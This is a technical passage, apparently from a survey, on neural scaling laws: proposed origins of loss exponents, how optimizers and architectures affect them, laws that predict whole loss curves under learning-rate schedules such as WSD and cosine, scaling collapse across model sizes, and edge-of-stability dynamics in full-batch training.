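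All of these calculations keep the features fixed, whereas a real network changes its features as it trains. This could matter in Li and colleagues' version, where the features determine a and the target function determines b. If better features flattened the spectrum from a = 1.5 to a = 1.2, the time exponent would rise from 0.2 to 0.25 and the size exponent would stay at 0.3. Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan later solved a model whose features adapt, in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (2025). Adaptation nearly doubled the time exponent for hard targets and left it unchanged for easy ones.

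### What could supply the power law

In the regression model, the power law in the loss comes from an assumed power law in the spectrum. Researchers disagree about what produces the power law in the loss of real networks.

One proposal derives the exponent from the geometry of the data. It assumes that the data lie near a d-dimensional surface, which N parameters can divide into about N regions, each of width N^(−1/d). A linear approximation within a region has an error proportional to the width squared, so the squared error falls as N^(−4/d). An exponent of 0.35 would need a surface of about 11 dimensions, which can be tested by measuring d separately. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* objects that sequences of discrete tokens have no obvious surface of this kind, so the proposal suits images better than text.

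Michaud and colleagues (2023) suppose instead that a model learns discrete skills, starting with those needed most often in the data. If the frequency of skill k falls as k^(−(1+α)), a model with room for N skills has an avoidable loss proportional to N^(−α). Learning a skill takes some minimum number of examples, so a model trained on D tokens learns about D^(1/(1+α)) skills and has an avoidable loss proportional to D^(−α/(1+α)). This is the regression result with a = b = 1 + α. Because both exponents depend only on α, the refitted Chinchilla size exponent of 0.348 implies a data exponent of 0.26, but the fitted value is 0.366. The mismatch is evidence against the simplest version of the theory, in which every skill needs the same number of parameters and the same number of examples. Michaud and colleagues' own fit to the Pythia language models left out the loss floor, so it understates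 the exponent.

Two other accounts don't require a power law in the data. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), Liu, Liu and Gore assume that a network of width m represents far more than m features, so the features' directions must overlap. Two random directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m. If this interference causes most of the loss, the loss falls as 1/m for a broad range of feature frequencies. They compared open language models of different widths and found that the loss fell roughly this way. When N grows as the cube of the width, 1/m becomes N^(−1/3), which is also close to the Chinchilla value. However, the overlap argument does not include training time.

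*Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (2026) derives an exponent for training time from the softmax, the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities. To give one answer a probability near 1, the scores must keep growing. If r is the size of the weights that produce the scores, only examples within a distance of about 1/r from the boundary between two answers still add much to the loss, so the loss is proportional to 1/r. Its slope with respect to r is proportional to 1/r², and so is the rate at which r grows. After training time t, r is therefore proportional to t^(1/3) and the loss to t^(−1/3). The only requirement on the data is that the correct distributions be sharply peaked, as they often are in text. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) extends the argument to the softmaxes inside a transformer, each of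 which can add a term with the same exponent.

The published Chinchilla data exponents, from 0.28 to 0.37, include one third. That is weak confirmation, because the fits determine the exponent so loosely.

### An exponent predicted from text

A stronger test would be to predict different exponents for different texts before fitting any curve of loss against the amount of data. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) do this in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, using two properties of the text. One is the correlation between tokens n places apart, which falls as n^(−c). The other is the uncertainty about the next token given the previous n, whose distance from its limit shrinks as n^(−g).

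With D training tokens, sampling noise in the measured correlations is about D^(−1/2). A model can detect a correlation only where n^(−c) is above that noise, so it can use context up to a distance of about D^(1/(2c)). Putting this distance into the second formula gives an avoidable loss that falls as D^(−g/(2c)).

| Text | c | g | Predicted data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories (short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) | 0.88 | 0.325 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
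| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | 0.94 | 0.265 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

For TinyStories, a model needs 3.4 times as many training tokens to use context twice as far back. Cagnetta and colleagues trained GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style transformers on subsets of these texts, and the measured exponents agreed with the predictions within their uncertainties over most of the range. They also plotted a separate loss curve for each context length. After rescaling with the values of c and g, these curves nearly coincided, which is less likely to happen by chance than a match in a single slope.

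The prediction depends partly on trained models, because long contexts recur too rarely to count, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated g from the losses of trained networks. Several architectures gave consistent values, which supports treating g as a property of the text. The experiments reached useful contexts of only a few tens of tokens. The rescaling also treats the uncertainty as a power law with no floor, so 0.185 isn't directly comparable with the Chinchilla exponent of 0.37.

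### Power laws from data that have none

*On the origin of neural scaling laws* tests whether the loss can follow a power law when the data contain none. The experiments trained two-layer transformers to predict the next step of a random walk on a graph of 8,192 points with about 53,000 random links. At each point, the walk chooses among roughly 13 neighbours with equal probability. Neither the graph nor the walk contains a power law, yet the loss followed one closely. The squared error of the power-law fit was about 7 times smaller than that of the best exponential fit for loss as a function of model size, and 24 times smaller for loss as a function of the amount of data.

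The paper then uses data that is progressively closer to real text. The second row below uses sequences generated from the frequencies of adjacent token pairs in a collection of web pages. The next two use text generated by small transformers trained on those pages. All rows are for two-layer models parametrized with µP.

| Training data | Size exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk on a random graph | 1.03 | 0.75 |
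| Token-pair statistics | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Output of a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Output of a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Web text | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The size exponent halves as the data become more like language, so the data clearly affect it, even though the power law need not come from them. The walk's data exponent doesn't refute the one-third account, since 13 equally likely answers are not a peaked distribution. But the walk does show that power-law scaling doesn't require power laws in the data. The training method also affects the exponents. Counting the transitions in the walk would give a data exponent of 1, so the transformer improves more slowly with data than a table of counts would.

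### Whether architecture changes the exponent

Ordinary changes to an architecture seem to change the constant in the scaling law more than the exponent. Hestness and colleagues found this in 2017 for recurrent networks. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, going from two to four layers under µP changed the exponent for model size on web text only from 0.50 to 0.51. A two-layer model with the standard parametrization gave 0.35, nearly the same as the exponent Besiroglu and colleagues fitted to much deeper models.

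The difference between 0.35 and 0.50 might mean that µP, which keeps every layer learning features as width grows, makes better use of extra parameters. If so, the best number of tokens per parameter would rise with the compute budget. But the standard runs also used contexts of 100 tokens and batches of 512 sequences, while the µP runs used contexts of 50 tokens and batches of 100 sequences. Any of these differences could have affected the slope.

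Larger differences between architectures may matter more. Cagnetta and colleagues' formula assumes that a model quickly learns to use whatever context the data reveal. They expect shallow networks and methods with fixed features not to do this and to have much smaller exponents. In hierarchical toy languages, convolutional networks can do better than the formula predicts, because they apply the same rule at every position. An exponent may therefore depend on both the dataset and the broad class of architecture.

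### Whether the optimizer changes the exponent

In the regression model, an optimizer can change the time exponent. If it divides the gradient in each mode by the square root of that mode's eigenvalue, the effective spectrum falls as k^(−0.75) instead of k^(−1.5), and the time exponent doubles from 0.2 to 0.4. The size exponent stays at 0.3 because training reaches the same minimum either way if it runs long enough.

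In *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, Ramani and Jain (2026) argue that the size exponent changes too. They trained only the last layer of networks whose other weights were random. With input eigenvalues falling as k^(−2), the size exponent was 0.12 for gradient descent and 0.31 for the natural gradient, which rescales every mode by its full eigenvalue. But they stopped gradient descent after 2,000 steps, while they solved the natural-gradient problem exactly. If the features have roughly the same spectrum as the inputs, gradient descent had learned about 77 modes by then, according to the formula for k*. Their fits used models with 200 to 5,000 features, so gradient descent had not had time to use most of them. A method that rescales by the square root of the eigenvalue would have learned about 6,000 modes, enough for every model, and its measured exponent was also 0.31.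 The difference in exponents therefore probably comes from stopping gradient descent early, not from a change in what a larger model can achieve.

Lee, Basil and colleagues (2026) reported the opposite result in *Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling*. They trained a single softmax layer with 32 inputs and 128 possible answers to reproduce the labels of a fixed layer of the same shape, using new examples at every step. They split the loss into a part due to the weights being too small and a part due to the weights pointing in the wrong direction.

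| Optimizer | Exponent of the size-of-weights part, in steps | Exponent of the direction part, in steps | Exponent of the tuned loss, in data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.341 |
| Adam | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.341 |

With Adam the weights grow faster, but the error in their direction hardly falls. A higher learning rate reduces the first part of the loss and increases the second, so the best learning rate balances them. If the exponents of the two parts are x and y, the loss at that rate falls as D^(−(2x+y)/3). The theory predicts 2x + y = 1 for any optimizer it covers, which makes the tuned exponent one third. Lee and colleagues also tested five other optimizers, including Muon, which adjusts the update to each weight matrix so that it is about equally large in every direction. Six of the seven had tuned exponents within 2.5 per cent of one third. The seventh, which uses only the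 sign of each gradient, came that close only when they also tuned the batch size.

These optimizers still differed in the constant, so some needed less data than others. The agreement also depends on retuning the learning rate for each amount of data, because Adam's loss at fixed settings follows no single power law. Lee and colleagues used no hidden layers or weight decay, and did not test the result in transformers.

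Comparisons on language models are harder to interpret. Wen and colleagues fitted separate Chinchilla laws and got a data exponent of 0.28 for AdamW and 0.21 for Muon. They used these fits to predict that Muon, which was ahead at smaller sizes, would have a higher loss than AdamW at 7 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter. Their fitted constants give a difference of only 0.002 nats, which is too small to rely on because the typical errors of the two fits are 0.003 and 0.005.

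Volkova and colleagues show that fitting a separate scaling law to each optimizer is a poor way to compare exponents. They trained models of 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters with five optimizers, at 30 to 200 tokens per parameter. For OLMo-style models, the fitted data exponent was 0.38 for AdamW and 0.27 for Muon. But the fitted loss floor also differed, at 2.11 nats for AdamW and 1.90 for Muon, even though both were trained on the same text. The fitted constants were therefore probably compensating for one another, as in the Chinchilla fits. Removing single runs from the fit shifted the constants together, along curves that predicted nearly the same losses.

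Their alternative keeps AdamW's exponents and floor for every optimizer and fits only two factors, one multiplying the model size and one multiplying the data. When fitted only to models below 1 billion parameters and tested on the 1.5-billion-parameter models, this alternative more than halved the squared error. The size factor was close to 1 throughout. The data factor for Muon was 2.1 on the OLMo-style models and 1.4 on LLaMA-style models trained on a different dataset, so it depends on more than the optimizer.

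Better extrapolation does not prove that the exponents are equal. On the OLMo-style models, the shared law's reported errors are about 20 times those of the separate fits, so the shared law may be too rigid. Volkova and colleagues' theory also gives accelerated gradient descent a larger exponent than plain gradient descent. They reconcile this with shared exponents by assuming that the theoretical loss converts nonlinearly to the measured loss. The experiments do not test this assumption.

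Speedups offer a more direct comparison because, if two optimizers have the same exponents, the better one's advantage stays constant as training grows. According to Ramani and Jain, Chen and colleagues (2025) kept a compute advantage of about 1.4 times over AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters by scaling the hyperparameters carefully, whereas Wen and colleagues' speedups shrank to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. Volkova and colleagues cite Qiu and colleagues (2025) as finding that such gains can disappear when the hyperparameters are scaled incorrectly. A shrinking advantage could therefore come from worse tuning at large scale, just as bad tuning at small scale distorted Kaplan and colleagues' exponent. The evidence supports separating the effect of the data from that of the optimizer, up to a constant, only when experimenters retune each optimizer at every scale.

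## Laws for the whole loss curve under a changing learning rate

The Chinchilla law predicts the loss at the end of a completed run but not partway through, because most runs lower the learning rate as they go, and the loss at any step depends on all the learning rates used up to then. A run stopped while its learning rate is still high has a higher loss than if the learning rate had been lowered by that step, as happened in Kaplan and colleagues' short runs.

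Each run gives a final-loss law only one usable point. Tissue, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing*, calculate that collecting 100 such points, spaced 1,000 steps apart, takes 5.05 million training steps. A law for the whole curve can use every loss value from a single 50,000-step run, which is about 1 per cent as much training. Counting these values overstates the saving, because losses at neighbouring steps are not independent measurements. Researchers can also use a whole-curve law to compare schedules before training with them, which a final-loss law does not allow.

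### Constant, cosine and warmup-stable-decay schedules

Nearly all schedules begin with a warmup and differ in what follows. A constant schedule stays at the peak learning rate. A cosine schedule lowers it along half a cosine wave:

η_t = ½ η_max (1 + cos(πt/T))

Here T is the length of the run. Many developers stop lowering the learning rate at a tenth of its peak instead of at zero. Because the formula depends on T, anyone using it has to choose the length of the run in advance, and a finished run is awkward to continue.

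The warmup-stable-decay schedule (WSD) keeps the learning rate at its peak for most of the run and lowers it only at the end, typically over the last 10 to 20 per cent of steps. Developers can resume training from any point in the stable phase, so one long run can supply the starting points for several decays. According to Li and colleagues, the large models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 were trained with this schedule.

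Under WSD, the loss stays above that of a cosine run for most of training, then drops steeply when the decay, or annealing, begins, and ends about level with the cosine run or slightly below it. A cosine decay to zero has half the summed learning rate of a constant schedule, while WSD with a linear decay over the last fifth of training has 90 per cent of the constant schedule's sum.

### Two runs with the same summed learning rate

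Gradient noise explains why annealing lowers the loss. If we add random noise of variance 1 to every gradient of the parabola from the first section, the weight no longer settles at the minimum but keeps jittering around it. For small learning rates, the average loss from this jitter levels off near η/4, whatever the curvature. Lowering η therefore lowers the loss, but only after the old jitter has died away.

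Two runs minimize a loss with a steep direction (curvature 1) and a flat one (curvature 0.05). The first takes 100 steps at a learning rate of η = 0.1. The second takes 90 steps at η = 0.1 and then 50 at η = 0.02. Both start at distance 1 from the minimum in the flat direction and have a summed learning rate of 10.

| | Constant run | Two-stage run |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 100 | 140 |
| Distance left in the flat direction, without noise | 0.606 | 0.606 |
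| Loss from noise, steep direction | 0.0263 | 0.0079 |
| Loss from noise, flat direction | 0.0159 | 0.0140 |

The sum of the learning rates over all steps determines the progress toward the minimum, as in the gradient-flow calculation of the previous section. The noise depends on when the learning rate fell. Running 50 steps at the lower rate removes 70 per cent of the loss caused by noise in the steep direction but only 12 per cent in the flat direction, because noise decays more slowly where the curvature is low.

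The second run took 40 more steps. If the first run had taken those extra steps at η = 0.1, its distance in the flat direction would have fallen to 0.496, but its noise would not have fallen. A schedule has to divide a limited number of steps between reducing this distance and reducing the noise.

### A law with an annealing term

Tissue and colleagues add one term for annealing to a power law in the summed learning rate:

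L(s) = E + A·S₁^(−α) − C·S₂

S₁ is the sum of all learning rates up to step s. S₂ is the annealing area, which records how much the learning rate has fallen and how long ago. At each step i, one computes

m_i = ρ·m_(i−1) + (η_(i−1) − η_i)

and S₂ is the sum of these values so far. The factor ρ, set to 0.999 in their experiments, makes the effect of a reduction build up gradually. A reduction of Δη adds Δη to S₂ at the first step and approaches a total of Δη/(1 − ρ), or 1,000Δη, over a few thousand steps.

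They added this memory after experiments in which the learning rate fell and then rose again. The loss kept falling for some time after the learning rate began to rise, and the delay was more pronounced when the learning rate had fallen more steeply.

For a model of 594 million parameters with a peak learning rate of 0.0002, the fit gave E = 2.628, A = 0.429, α = 0.550 and C = 0.411. After 20,000 steps at the peak, S₁ is 4 and the power-law term is 0.20 nats. Reducing the learning rate to zero would eventually lower the loss by up to 0.08 nats. Reaching the same loss at a constant learning rate would take about 32,000 more steps.

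Tissue and colleagues fitted the constants to two 20,000-step runs, one with a constant learning rate and one with a cosine schedule, then predicted the full loss curves of 60,000-step runs under other schedules. The average error was about 0.2 per cent, or roughly 0.005 nats at these losses. One of these schedules raised the learning rate again several times, which neither fitted run had done.

The law also contradicted the conclusion of Hägele and colleagues (2024) that a decay shaped like 1 minus a square root beats a cosine-shaped decay, whatever the length of the decay. The law predicted that it would do so when the decay took up 10 per cent of the run, but not when it took up 50 per cent. New training runs of 50,000 steps matched both predictions. These results are better evidence for the law than a close fit, because the law was not fitted to runs of either kind.

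The law is accurate for ordinary schedules, but its annealing term still has a serious flaw that makes the law fail when an optimizer uses it to choose a schedule. S₂ keeps growing after the learning rate reaches zero, so the law predicts that the loss will keep falling even though the weights can no longer change. *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules* (Luo, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proves that minimising the predicted loss over all schedules gives a collapsed schedule. With the constants above and 20,000 steps, the schedule with the lowest predicted loss, among those that never raise the learning rate, stays at the peak for about 17,500 steps and then drops straight to zero. The law predicts that the loss will fall by another 0.075 nats over the last 2,500 steps.

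The coefficient C also varies between setups. Tissue and colleagues found that annealing lowers the loss more for larger models, and multiplied C by a power of the parameter count. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026) tests the same term on models trained on a mixture of text and image captions. Annealing lowered the text loss more in larger models, and offset much of the increase in loss caused by having little text in the mixture. On captions, the benefit of annealing did not depend on model size. The law predicted held-out runs closely once C could vary with model size and the mixture. The fitted memory factor was 0.996, so the effect of a learning-rate reduction builds up over about 250 steps instead of 1,000.

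### The multi-power law

Luo and colleagues studied the effect of lowering the learning rate by comparing runs with the same summed learning rate. In one experiment, a run took 8,000 steps at 0.0003 and then 3,000 steps at 0.00009, for a summed learning rate of 2.67. A run held constant at 0.0003 reaches the same sum at step 8,900. The difference between the two runs' losses when each reaches that sum is the benefit of the reduction.

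The benefit grew quickly at first and then slowly. A fitted power curve gives 0.048 nats after 100 steps at the lower rate, 0.072 after 1,000 and 0.081 after 3,000. The law with the annealing area implies an exponential curve, which levels off at 0.079 within a few hundred steps and fitted the data less well. The eventual benefit was roughly proportional to the reduction in learning rate. How fast it arrived depended on the new learning rate and hardly at all on how long the first stage had lasted.

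Schedules with several stages behaved in nearly the same way at each reduction. Luo and colleagues therefore treat any decay as a series of small reductions and add up their benefits:

L(t) = E + A·(S₁(t) + S_W)^(−α) − B·Σ_k (η_(k−1) − η_k)·G(η_k^(−γ)·S_k(t))

G(x) = 1 − (1 + Cx)^(−β)

The first two terms give the loss of a constant run with the same summed learning rate, where S₁ is the sum after warmup and S_W the sum during warmup. In the sum over steps k, η_(k−1) − η_k is the size of the learning-rate reduction at step k, and B converts it into nats. S_k(t) is the learning rate summed from step k to the present. G rises from 0 toward 1 as S_k(t) grows, so a recent reduction has produced only part of its eventual drop in loss. The factor η_k^(−γ) makes the speed of this rise depend on the new learning rate. The law has seven fitted constants and is named after the several power laws it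 combines.

To test the law, they trained models of 25, 100 and 400 million parameters. For each size, they fitted it to three loss curves: a constant run and a cosine run of 24,000 steps each, and a two-stage run of 16,000 steps. They then predicted the loss curves of constant and cosine runs three times as long, two forms of WSD, and two-stage runs with different learning-rate reductions. The table compares the law's errors on these runs with those of the law proposed by Tissue and colleagues.

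| Model size | Law | Average error (nats) | Worst error (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 million | Annealing area | 0.0047 | 0.47 |
| 25 million | Multi-power | 0.0039 | 0.40 |
| 100 million | Annealing area | 0.0068 | 0.94 |
| 100 million | Multi-power | 0.0038 | 0.58 |
| 400 million | Annealing area | 0.0071 | 1.00 |
| 400 million | Multi-power | 0.0053 | 0.70 |

Repeating a 25-million-parameter run with different random seeds changed the loss by only about 0.001 nats, so chance doesn't explain all the error in either law. The multi-power law is more accurate at every size, but the gain is modest for a formula with more constants. Its advantage is larger over a Chinchilla-style power law, which predicts only the final loss. For a 128,000-step cosine run, the multi-power law's error in final loss was less than a third as large, and its fitting runs took about a fifth of the compute.

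The law describes changes of schedule for a single model, batch size and peak learning rate. Its form also held at other batch sizes, but with different constants. Its accuracy fell somewhat when the peak learning rate was doubled, and Luo and colleagues report visible deviations on very long runs. They suspect these deviations come from their simplifying assumptions, such as a fixed β and a benefit that doesn't depend on earlier learning rates.

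### Searching for a better schedule

A law that predicts the loss for any schedule can be used to search for the best one. Luo and colleagues adjusted the learning rate at each of thousands of steps to minimise the predicted final loss, requiring only that the rate never rise. The resulting schedule resembled WSD, although the law had been fitted without any WSD runs. The learning rate stayed at its peak and then fell roughly as (1 − u)^1.5, where u is the completed fraction of the decay. It ended below a twentieth of the peak.

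In real training runs, the optimized schedule reached a final loss more than 0.02 nats below that of the cosine schedule. It also beat WSD with a tuned decay length, by a smaller margin. These results show that the law, unlike the earlier one, is accurate enough to guide a search for schedules, even though such a search favors schedules whose loss the law underestimates.

They are weaker evidence that cosine schedules are worse in general, because the search kept the peak at 0.0003. Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling*, find that the best peak for a cosine schedule is about twice the best peak for WSD. Comparing the schedules at the same peak can therefore disadvantage cosine, which may account for some of the 0.02 nats.

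The recommended length of the decay also depends on how the peak learning rate is chosen. With a fixed peak, the law of Tissue and colleagues puts the best decay at 10 to 20 per cent of the run. When Schaipp and colleagues retuned the peak for each schedule, a linear decay over nearly the whole run did better. On a model with 124 million parameters, it reached a loss of 2.954, against 2.966 for the best run with a 20 per cent decay.

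### Signal learned and noise forgotten

The power laws in these formulas come from fits, but a solvable model produces nearly the same ones. Li and colleagues analysed SGD on the regression model of the previous section, with the same exponents a for the eigenvalues and b for the initial loss. Up to constant factors, the avoidable loss of a model with N modes at summed learning rate t is

N^(−(b−1)) + e(t) + ∫₀ᵗ K(t − z)·[e(z) + σ²]·g(z) dz

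where e(t) = (1 + t)^(−(b−1)/a) and K(t) = (1 + t)^(−(2−1/a)).

The first two terms come from the noiseless calculation. They are the loss from modes that the model lacks and the signal e(t) still to be learned. The integral adds up the noise from every earlier moment z. The noise entering at z is proportional to g(z), the learning rate divided by the batch size. It comes from the remaining error e(z), which makes gradients differ between minibatches, and from random errors in the labels, with variance σ². K, which the paper calls the forgetting kernel, gives the share of that noise still present at time t.

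With a = 1.5 and b = 1.3, as in the earlier example, the signal term falls as t^(−0.2) and old noise fades as t^(−1.33), so noise that entered ten times as long ago contributes about a twentieth as much. Both power laws come from summing over modes. Li and colleagues show that integrating their formula by parts gives one nearly equivalent to the multi-power law.

Luo and colleagues also derived a similar law from a noisy quadratic loss. In the derived law, how quickly a learning-rate reduction takes effect depends only on the sum of the learning rates since the reduction, but fitting real models also required the factor η_k^(−γ). They suggest the difference arises because changing the learning rate changes the curvature of a real network's loss, which cannot happen with a quadratic loss.

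The regression model explains why a late decay can beat a continuous one. If a run of 100,000 steps lowers its learning rate exponentially throughout, from the peak to 1/100,000 of the peak, its summed learning rate is only about a twelfth of that of a constant-rate run. In the example, this leaves 63 per cent more signal to learn than the constant-rate run does. If the same decline happens only in the last fifth of the run, the sum is 18 per cent lower than at a constant rate and the remaining signal is 4 per cent higher, while the noise still has enough time at low learning rates to fade. For hard tasks such as this one, the share of the run needed for decay shrinks as the run gets longer.

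On language models, Li and colleagues fitted the formula to one run in which the learning rate dropped twice, at 80 and 90 per cent of training. The fitted formula accurately predicted the loss in cosine and WSD runs for models of 400 million and 1 billion parameters. The schedule that minimised the predicted loss for a 1-billion-parameter model again resembled WSD, and training with it reached a lower final loss than training with the three standard schedules. These tests support the shape of the formula, but they don't show that a language model has the fixed modes assumed in the derivation, because Li and colleagues fitted the constants to the model's loss curve instead of calculating them from the curvature of its loss landscape.

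### A bound from convex optimization

Schaipp and colleagues reached similar conclusions about schedules without assuming a spectrum. They used a bound that Defazio and colleagues (2023) had proved for SGD on convex losses, where every local minimum is also a global minimum. The bound limits how far the loss at the last step can be above its minimum, and it depends on the schedule, the starting distance R from the minimum and the maximum gradient size G.

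For a constant schedule of T steps with the best constant learning rate, the bound is

(RG/√T) · √(1 + H), where H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(T − 1)

H grows like the logarithm of T. For T = 100,000, the bound is 3.6·RG/√T with a constant schedule, 2.2·RG/√T with a linear decay over the last fifth of the run, and 2.0·RG/√T with a linear decay over the whole run. Decay removes the logarithm, so its advantage over a constant schedule increases slowly with the length of the run.

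When plotted step by step, the bound closely resembles the loss curve of a 210-million-parameter language model, including the sudden drop under WSD. The drop is clear only if the gradients don't shrink toward zero during training. Either gradient noise or kinks in the loss can keep them large, so the bound doesn't show which one causes the drop in language models.

Schaipp and colleagues then used the bound to choose learning rates. For a WSD run tuned for 50,000 steps, they calculated that the learning rate should be multiplied by 0.525 to extend the run to 100,000 steps, and by 0.375 to extend it to 200,000. In experiments with models of 124 and 210 million parameters, these lower rates reduced the final loss by about 0.01 nats compared with keeping the old rate. Achieving the same reduction by training longer would have taken 6 to 7 per cent more steps. The bound also predicts that the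 best peak learning rate for a full linear decay is about twice the best peak for a decay over the final 20 per cent of steps, and a sweep on the smaller model matched this ratio almost exactly.

The agreement is surprising because the theory assumes SGD on a convex loss, while most of the experiments used AdamW on networks whose loss is not convex. An upper bound also need not have the same shape as the curve it bounds, and the paper does not explain the match. When the learning rate decays, the bound falls as 1/√T whatever the data, so it can rank schedules but cannot explain why scaling exponents differ between texts.

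### Loss curves that coincide across model sizes

The laws so far describe one model under many schedules. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, kept the schedule fixed and compared models of different sizes. They trained each model for its compute-optimal number of tokens and rescaled its loss curve. If x is the completed fraction of training, the rescaled loss is

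ℓ(x) = (L(x) − E) / (L(1) − E)

Each rescaled curve shows the avoidable loss divided by its final value, so every curve ends at 1. The curves of different models nearly coincided over the whole run, which the paper calls scaling collapse.

For a constant learning rate, collapse follows from the Chinchilla form. At the compute-optimal point, the data penalty is α/β times the size penalty. At fraction x of the run, the data penalty is x^(−β) times its final value, and the size penalty has not changed. Dividing by the final avoidable loss gives

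ℓ(x) = ((α/β)·x^(−β) + 1) / (α/β + 1)

Model size cancels out, so with the exponents from the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues, every compute-optimal model would have 1.64 times its final avoidable loss a tenth of the way through training. If data grow too fast or too slowly with model size, the ratio of the two penalties changes with model size and the curves no longer coincide.

Qiu and colleagues used the noisy parabola to compare a run under any learning-rate schedule with a run at a constant learning rate, at points where the two runs' summed learning rates are equal. The predicted difference in loss is a constant times the difference in learning rate times the measured variance of the gradient noise. The constant is 1/4 in theory, and 0.21 worked across several schedules, model sizes and training lengths in experiments on transformers trained to predict image data. The formula has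 only one fitted constant, but using it requires a reference run and measurements of the noise. The ratio of the noise to the avoidable loss depended on the fraction of training completed and hardly on model size, so a schedule distorts all the rescaled curves in the same way.

Learning-rate decay made the match even closer. Late in training, the differences between model sizes became smaller than the differences between repeated runs of one model with different random seeds. This can happen because the rescaling divides each curve by its own final loss. A run whose loss is high by chance at 80 per cent of training tends to finish high too, so the division cancels much of the shared noise. Decay also limits the new noise added between those two points.

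Because the match is so close, small mistakes in scaling become visible. When Qiu and colleagues used the same learning rate at every width instead of µP, the curves separated even among small networks whose final losses were virtually identical. For transformers trained on chess games, they raised the exponent relating training tokens to model size from its estimated optimum of 1.02 to 1.2, and the curves clearly separated although the final losses got only slightly worse. The transformers in these tests had only about 10 to 80 million parameters, mostly differed in width alone, and used no weight decay.

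### Monitoring large runs

*Scaling with Collapse* (Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested collapse on language models whose width, depth, batch size and weight decay all changed with size. At 20 tokens per parameter, the curves of models from 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters roughly coincided, over a thousandfold range of compute. This required the same schedule, the same number of tokens per parameter, and the same AdamW averaging window at every size. The averaging window is the fraction of the run over which AdamW averages its past updates, and weight decay controls it. The published curves of the Llama-2 family do not coincide, because tokens per parameter and the averaging window varied between its models.

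Bergsma and colleagues then trained a family of models called Celerity, from 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters, with these quantities matched. During the 1.8-billion-parameter run, a numerical fault made the rescaled curve drift from those of the other sizes well before the ordinary loss curve turned upward. Without a reference curve, engineers have to judge by eye whether a bump in the loss will pass or they should restart from an earlier point. The team also fitted a formula for the rescaled curve on small models and used it to predict the final losses of unfinished large runs, so they could stop runs with bad settings early.

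The simple derivation by Qiu and colleagues doesn't fully explain the collapse seen in the larger models of Bergsma and colleagues. In the derivation, the curves coincide only after subtracting the loss floor E, and in Qiu and colleagues' experiments an offset far from E ruined the match. But Bergsma and colleagues got the best alignment by subtracting nothing and dividing by the final training loss.

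Bergsma and colleagues describe collapse as a signature of compute-efficient training, but their conditions support a narrower claim, that the models train alike. Collapse requires the settings to match across sizes, and they would also match if every model averaged its updates over the same badly chosen fraction of the run. A curve that departs from the others is good evidence that something changed with scale, but checking whether the models train well still requires a search over the settings on at least one of the smaller models.

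## How the learning rate acts in full-batch training

The loss in the quadratic models of the earlier sections has constant curvature, so without gradient noise, a constant learning rate affects only the speed of training, unless it is so large that training diverges. In a real network, the curvature of the loss changes as the weights move, and the learning rate limits how high the curvature can rise. This limit is easiest to see in full-batch training, which has no gradient noise.

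### Rising sharpness and the edge of stability

In 2021, Cohen and colleagues trained networks by gradient descent and tracked the sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. The sharpness almost always rose while it was below 2/η, and they called this rise progressive sharpening. One network had two hidden layers of 200 neurons and learned to classify 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. With η = 0.01, its sharpness climbed to 2/η = 200. The weights then began to jump back and forth along the top eigenvector, further each time, as they would on a parabola that is too steep. The jumps were at first too small to affect the loss, but after about 215 steps the loss shot up.

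On a parabola, training would have diverged at this point, but here the sharpness stayed at or just above 200 for the rest of the run. The loss went up and down from step to step but kept falling over longer stretches. Cohen and colleagues named this regime the edge of stability. At other learning rates, the sharpness levelled off at the corresponding value of 2/η. With Polyak momentum, it levelled off at the higher threshold for that method.

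Another experiment shows that the learning rate was limiting the sharpness. Cohen and colleagues trained with η = 2/200 until the sharpness levelled off at 200, then cut η to 2/300 at step 6,000. The sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped at the new threshold of 300.

A small enough learning rate avoids the edge but makes training slow. With cross-entropy, the loss that language models use, the small network took 3,700 steps at such a rate and 1,000 at a larger one. The sharpness of VGG, a standard image network, rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6 when the learning rate was close to zero, so avoiding the edge would require η below 0.0009.

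### Why training doesn't diverge

In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) follow the process in a vision transformer, a transformer that classifies images, trained on part of CIFAR-10 with η = 0.01. The network's sharpness reached 200 near step 2,900. The weights began to jump along the top eigenvector, and the jumps grew until they raised the loss. Then the sharpness quickly fell below 200, the jumps shrank, and the sharpness started to rise again. This cycle repeated until about step 3,600, when a second eigenvalue of the Hessian reached 200 and the weights began to jump in two directions at once.

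The sudden fall in sharpness can't happen on a parabola, because its curvature is constant. Damian, Nichani and Lee (2023) explained it by expanding the loss to third order, one order further than usual. Let w̄ be the centre of the jumps, u the top eigenvector and x the current displacement along it. The gradient at the displaced point is

∇L(w̄ + xu) = ∇L(w̄) + x·S·u + ½x²·∇S + …

where S is the sharpness at w̄ and ∇S is its gradient, the direction in weight space in which sharpness rises fastest. The term x·S·u changes sign with x and produces the jumps. The term ½x²·∇S has the same sign on both sides of the centre, so its effects add up from step to step. Gradient descent subtracts η times the gradient, so every step also moves the weights toward lower sharpness, and larger jumps move them further. This feedback is called self-stabilization.

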